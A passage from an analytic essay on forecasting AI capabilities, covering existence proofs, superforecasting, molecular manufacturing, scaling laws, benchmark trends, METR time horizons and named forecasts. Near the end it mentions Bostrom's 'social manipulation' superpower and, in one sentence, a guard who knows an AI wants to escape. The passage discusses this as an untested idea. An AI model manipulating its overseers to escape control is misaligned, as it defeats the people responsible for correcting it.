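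Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides are answering different questions. If AI designs a good drug in a week and hospitals take eight years to adopt it, Amodei would be right about how quickly the drug was discovered, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about how slowly it reached patients. A claim about what a superintelligence could invent needs less evidence than a claim about what the world would look like afterwards, because the second also depends on how quickly people adopt the inventions.

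They also disagree about discovery itself. In July 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI might slow science down, because scientists were already publishing far more papers without making faster progress, and AI would add more papers. To answer this, Amodei would have to argue that a clever enough system would lead to better questions as well as more answers.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. In November 2025 its team published a joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor, in which both groups agreed that a strong enough general AI, developed and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology. They still disagree, mainly about whether anyone will build and deploy such a system soon. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it could be only a year or two away, but could also take much longer. His estimate affects when the ten years of fast progress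 might start, but it isn't evidence of how much is left to discover in biology.

### What nature already does

Another way to set a lower limit is to find something that already does what people doubt is possible. For example, birds prove that objects heavier than air can fly.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine can be generally intelligent on that much power. Today's AI may learn much less efficiently than the brain does. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an estimate that a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by adulthood. If a language model trained with 10<sup>29</sup> operations were only as capable as a person, it would have used 100,000 times as many operations as the brain. In that case, a much more efficient way of learning must exist, because brains use one, but engineers can't tell from this comparison how to find it.

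They also point to living things, including the fruit flies mentioned earlier, to suggest how fast an industry run by AI and robots could grow. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days. If an automated factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of all factories worked on making more factories, their number would double about every two and a half years, more than 450 times as long as duckweed takes.

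Like the fruit flies, duckweed doesn't show that machines could do the same, because machines need mines, furnaces and thousands of different parts. An existence proof gives a firm lower limit only for things that resemble the example in the ways that matter, and nobody knows which ways matter for self-copying factories.

### What the best people already do

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions will best serve one's goals. Sotala asks how much better than people a machine could become at this, and looks for existence proofs among human experts.

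Research on expertise suggests that experts mostly recognise situations instead of reasoning them out. In one case, a firefighting lieutenant sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, and without knowing why, he ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed, but he had seen enough kitchen fires to notice that this one was unusual.

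People develop this kind of skill only where reliable patterns exist and they quickly find out whether they were right. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau classed weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots as good performers, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts as bad ones. A superintelligence might do far better than people where patterns exist but human experts get too little feedback to learn them, though it would do no better where no such patterns exist.

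Some people are good at predicting political events, even though the task looks hopeless at first. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. He scored the answers on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.5.

| | Score | Equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of |
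|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Best participants, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Best participants, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

The second-year questions were different and may have been easier, so the last row could exaggerate the improvement. But the best participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects.

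It is fairly safe to assume that a superintelligence could forecast political events up to a year ahead at least as well as the best people, and could answer thousands of such questions at once. It may not be able to forecast much further ahead, since human accuracy on these questions falls towards chance at three to five years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can improve much on human forecasts at any range, and predicted that it would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

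Sotala thinks there is room for a superintelligence to predict events better than people do. People imagining how events will unfold can handle only about three causes and six steps, according to the psychologist Gary Klein, while computer models can have thousands of variables. Sotala also notes that the superforecasters in Philip Tetlock's research probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the other participants, and takes this to mean that a small improvement in method can bring a large gain in accuracy. But Tetlock's results would also fit if a few factors account for most of what anyone can predict, in which case adding thousands more would help very little.

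Sotala's discussion of learning cites a long-running study of exceptionally able young people in the United States. The table shows how many of them later held a patent.

| Group | Share with a patent |
|---|---|
| General population | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% in ability | 3.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 19% |

Ability evidently keeps making a difference up to the highest level the study measured, although some of the gap may come from better schools and contacts. Sotala sees no reason for the benefits to stop at the limits of human biology. That is a sensible guess, but the table ends at the most able people, so any forecast beyond them is an extrapolation.

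The abstract of an early draft, Sotala (2016), went further, saying it was still plausible that AI systems could become dominant actors within days or weeks. In the revised version, Sotala concludes only that nobody can rule out AI developing significant real-world abilities in a relatively brief time. The more cautious wording is an improvement, but neither claim sets a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do, because being unable to rule out an outcome is no reason to expect it.

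### Designing what nobody can build yet

Known physics may show that something is possible even if no person or other living thing has done it. The American engineer Eric Drexler calls this method exploratory engineering. The designer uses only well-tested physics, leaves wide safety margins wherever a number is uncertain, and tries to show that a machine would work even though nobody has the tools to make it. A real design would probably be quite different and better, but the crude one shows that at least this much is possible.

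Space travel is the classic success. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published a study of how rockets could leave the Earth, based on the equation

v = u ln(m<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>)

where v is the speed a rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are its masses before and after burning its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The rocket therefore has to weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as it does when the fuel is gone, so 88% of it must be fuel. That is difficult but clearly not impossible, and anyone in 1903 who trusted the equation could have known it.

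The first satellite went up 54 years later. The equation would have been just as true if it had taken 20 years or 200.

### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler's own main example is far more controversial. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems* he described machines with moving parts a few nanometres across, made of materials like diamond. Tiny arms would press reactive molecules against a surface at exact points, so that chemical bonds formed only where the designer wanted. A desktop factory made up of huge numbers of these arms could produce about a kilogram of goods an hour, including parts for more factories.

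If a superintelligence could build this, the lower limit on its abilities would be very high, and people who worry about AI have often relied on it. The full argument needs at least five premises:

1. Machine parts this small can be stable.
2. The arms can hold a molecule steady enough, although heat shakes everything.
3. Suitable reactions exist for every part, with very few errors.
4. There is a way to get from today's tools to the first such machine.
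5. A superintelligence could find that way and follow it with the equipment and time it had.

Exploratory engineering is strongest on the first two. For example, heat makes the tip of an arm wander by about √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives 0.02 nanometres. That is roughly an eighth of the distance between bonded carbon atoms in diamond (about 0.15 nanometres), so the arm should usually be accurate enough.

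The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley disputed the third premise in 2001. He argued that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near it, which would take many "fingers". Since the fingers would be made of atoms too, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His arms would bring whole reactive molecules together, and the molecules would then react by ordinary chemistry. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by following instructions. In their published 2003 exchange, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and make only the kinds of material that life can make, and that no known chemistry of this sort produces diamond or steel.

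Smalley's first objection fails against what Drexler proposed, but his second is good. The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can build proteins to order. It is much weaker evidence about whether dry machines could build diamond, just as duckweed is weak evidence about factories. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed the subject, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, and recommended experiments.

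In 2023 titotal, the physicist who analysed the falling apple, reviewed those experiments and argued that even a superintelligence would need a long period of trial and error. The review described a small field with many simulations and very little laboratory success with diamond. Critics replied that slow progress by a few poorly funded researchers is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. They also said that diamond was only one example, and that an AI could start with proteins or DNA, which laboratories already make to order.

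The first reply is fair, but it weakens titotal's evidence without adding any for the other side. The second changes the claim: machines made of protein are a much safer lower limit, because every living cell contains some, but their existence doesn't show that making a kilogram of diamond parts an hour is possible.

Laboratory results give some support to the idea of placing atoms mechanically, though none is close to a machine that can build another machine. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester built an artificial molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. The machine took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds up to 20 a second. More recently, CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported using specially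 designed molecules to repeatedly remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon tip.

So the third and fourth premises are still open, and the fifth depends on them. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure of each of the first two but only 20% sure of the third. Then this argument can't make her more than 20% sure of the conclusion, however precise the calculations about heat and stiffness are. One successful experiment on the missing reactions could raise her confidence far more than a more careful design of the arms would.

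Even someone who was certain about all the physics wouldn't know when atom-by-atom manufacturing would arrive. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring it forward by years or decades, but they warn that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for special materials take time.

Suppose that getting from today's microscopes to Drexler's factory means building 40 sets of tools, each of which makes the next, and that building and testing each set takes at least three weeks. The process would then take more than two years, even if the designs were perfect and arrived instantly. If a cleverer design needed only ten sets, it would take at least seven months. If each set took six months, the ten-set design would take five years. Nobody knows how many sets would be needed or how long each would take.

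## Checking capability forecasts against what happened

Nobody can score a forecast about superintelligence yet. The nearest test is how well people predicted the abilities of existing AI systems. Overall progress has mostly followed its trend since 2024. Forecasts of when a system would gain a particular ability have been much less accurate, some too early and others too late.

### What scaling laws predict

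A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures its average error. To calculate it, you take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

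L = 1.69 + 406/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 411/D<sup>0.28</sup>

where L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. With 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss should be 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing power and should bring the loss down to 1.81.

These curves, known as scaling laws, have worked well. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

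But even when the formula predicts a model's loss exactly, you can't tell from the loss which skills the model has. A loss of 1.81, for example, doesn't tell you whether it can multiply. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication, and a smaller model gives the right answer a chance of one in 1,000, while a larger one is almost certain of it. The larger model's loss on those tokens is 6.9 lower, but that lowers the average over all tokens by only 0.000007, which is too little to notice on the curve.

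### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked, larger ones had, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If errors are independent, steady improvement on single tokens looks like this:

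| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Researchers see gradual progress if they give credit for each correct token, but if they grade only whole answers, they see almost no progress for a long time and then a jump.

Schaeffer's explanation makes the jumps much less mysterious, but it only partly solves the forecaster's problem. Someone who asks for a computer program needs the whole program to work. To predict when an AI will be able to write it, a forecaster needs to know how many steps the task takes and how errors in one step affect the others, and people seldom know this about real tasks.

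Later researchers tried to directly predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that performance on a task closely followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

Other attempts have been more successful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from the computing power used in training, without using the loss. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats scores on many benchmarks as signs of a few shared abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the training records of openly available models, whose scores rose on some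 tasks but levelled off or fell on others. The network's predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

A new model's scores may be fairly predictable if the test already exists and engineers build the model much like earlier ones. Both conditions often fail. Nobody can forecast scores on a test that hasn't been written. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 could have estimated the 2015 scores, but could not have foreseen the rapid gains in reading comprehension after 2016.

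In 2025, companies began training models heavily to reason through problems with checkable answers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% in less than a year. Most of the improvement that year didn't need larger training runs, so a forecaster who relied on their size would have missed it.

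### Broad and narrow measures

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimated trend of 14 or 15.

The trend is fairly new, though. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Extending that pace from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have given a forecast of about 154 for September 2026. That is 13 points too low, or most of a year's progress at the new pace.

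Scores on single benchmarks have risen much more suddenly. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had corrected the problems by then, after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, the best model at launch would have solved only about 9% of the others.

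A sudden rise like this can come from steady improvement. Suppose a system's odds of solving each problem double every month and a half:

| Time | Score |
|---|---|
| 6 months before launch | 0.3% |
| Launch | 5% |
| 3 months | 17% |
| 6 months | 46% |
| 9 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 93% |
| 14 months | 97% |

The odds improve at the same rate throughout, but most of the visible progress happens in about nine months. Epoch's index assumes this kind of S-shaped relation between ability and scores, so the index can rise in a straight line while scores on single tests jump suddenly. To predict when a jump will come, you have to know how hard the test is for AI, which is difficult to find out before the scores start to rise.

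Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. It consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules players have to discover, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, about 30% in July, and 62.7% on 3 September. GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. With a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing long inputs, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. A forecast of the best score for September could therefore have been right or badly wrong depending on the harness.

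In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two models from that year had exceeded its trends for cyber tasks. The general index was on trend, so anyone relying on it would have had little warning that AI was improving unusually fast at hacking.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the best-known attempt to put very different systems on one scale. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do most of the tasks so that METR can time them. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. The curve has the form

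p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For GPT-5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes k about 0.8. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks.

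The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system works on them, since AI usually finishes much faster. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system has an even chance at every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt and another third on none.

According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are closer to four months, and Epoch's index implies about the same rate. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a rise of five points on the index has gone with a doubling of the 80% horizon, so 15 points a year means three doublings, or one every four months.

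METR's time-horizon estimates became imprecise when the best models started to solve its hardest tasks. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable.

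Few long tasks are available for measuring capabilities. In January 2026 METR had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. Shorter tasks were scarce too. *how to game the metr plot* counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. It also points out that their topics are public, so a company could train for them without meaning to.

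The human times are also uncertain. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is better established than any single horizon.

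Part of the growth in AI time horizons may have taken less improvement than the chart suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best horizon grew from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, mostly within that easier range.

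All these horizons are for tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. These objections are a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast about jobs in general, but horizons in other fields have grown similarly from lower starting points, so his conclusion is too strong.

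METR tried to address some of these problems in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When they had to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

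### Real research tasks

OpenAI and Google have published AI success rates on their own researchers' tasks. From these rates, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks would be about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert already working on it might finish up to ten times faster. Real tasks also tend to be vaguer than test problems and to lack an automatic way to check the result.

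Naam also argues that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. At first sight OpenAI's *Research acceleration* contradicts him, because it reports that success on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. A rough calculation reconciles them. If we place each group of tasks at the middle of its range (on a logarithmic scale) and fit METR's kind of curve, we get the last two rows of this table:

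| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The last row is only a rough estimate because it extends the curve well beyond the data, though it agrees with Naam's 16 minutes. AI seems to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Forecasters should use the 50% horizon to judge whether AI will sometimes make a discovery and the 80% horizon to judge whether it can work unsupervised.

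Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

### How named forecasts scored

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts for numerical predictions about AI. Their median prediction for the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming-contest problems, was 14%. A model has already reached 33% on one set of those problems. The institute concluded that its median expert was probably underestimating progress by a lot.

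Another forecast proved too low within months. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted the length of task that AI could complete half the time without writing out any reasoning first. They expected this 50% horizon to reach seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they found that Astra's horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because their tasks are nearly too easy for Astra, but even the low end is more than twice the forecast for 2028.

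Experts close to the companies have also been too cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR estimated a 1.9-times speedup at Anthropic, though as we saw, the estimate changes a good deal with the method.

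The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress, at least at first. In February 2026 its authors graded their predictions for 2025. On the measures they could quantify, progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. They judged most of their other predictions to be on schedule.

One forecast that proved too high was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, by tdo (2025), noted that the scenario put the top score at 85% by mid-2025, when the actual best was about 75%. OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 82 had checks that could reject correct solutions. A system that failed those 82 but solved every other problem would score about 84%, so the forecast may have been too high partly because the test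 was faulty.

The scenario's fastest curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, only a few months before Claude Mythos Preview reached it in early 2026, according to METR's chart. Another commenter had thought the curve was clearly wrong because GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes in August 2025.

By November 2026 opinions about the scenario had split further. Mowshowitz wrote that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, had come to think that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam calculated that the scenario overestimated the length of the tasks AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had warned that AI might only manage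 much shorter tasks in the real world than on benchmarks, so this counts less against them than it seems to, though it counts heavily against anyone who took the scenario's task lengths literally.

In these cases, the sceptical forecasts were least accurate on tests whose answers a computer can check, and the optimistic ones were least accurate when forecasters assumed that a good benchmark score meant reliable work. Kurzweil's record had a similar weakness, since he predicted the price of computing better than he predicted what people would do with it.

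### A superpower that researchers have measured

Predictions that AI would become very persuasive came long before anyone could test them. Bostrom lists social manipulation as one of six superpowers a superintelligence might have, and in 2023 Sam Altman predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford have since tested this against skilled people. Their June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers, because people can say they agree without giving anything up.

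This supports Altman's prediction, at least for the kinds of persuasion in the study. It is much weaker evidence for the older idea that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Suppose canvassers get 10 people in 100 to donate and the AI gets 30. The AI is far better than the professionals, but 70 people still refuse. Many people are also already willing to give to charity. The study didn't test harder targets, such as a guard who knows that an AI wants to escape and who can end the conversation.

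### Measuring beyond human level

Most of these measures stop working near the top of human ability. METR's scale rates each task by how long it takes a person, so it can't include tasks that no person can finish. A system that scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires, and its score would be the same. People have to mark METR's new judgement tasks, and they may fail to recognise a good answer that they don't understand.

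Contests avoid this problem, so chess ratings can extend far above those of the best human players. Persuasion tests avoid it too, since researchers can keep counting donations however good the persuader becomes. Loss also has no human ceiling, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. But a lower perplexity, like a lower loss, doesn't show which skills the model has gained.

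Mowshowitz also describes a possible surprise from December 2026. US security agencies had issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography, and large technology companies were urging everyone to move quickly to ciphers that can withstand quantum computers. The details were still unclear, but he took the episode as a warning against assuming that AI will do only what is on some list.

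The record also covers a small range compared with what people predict. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 50% horizon grew from about four minutes to at least 16 hours, or about eight doublings. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 1,700 hours by mid-2028, or roughly ten months of full-time work. That fits the extrapolations Chan and colleagues cite, in which AI automates months-long research projects by then.

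People will be able to check that forecast in less than two years, though they will need much longer tasks. Nobody has ever checked a forecast about a machine as far beyond us as the one Chalmers imagined, and the trend might slow before reaching such a machine, as world population growth did.
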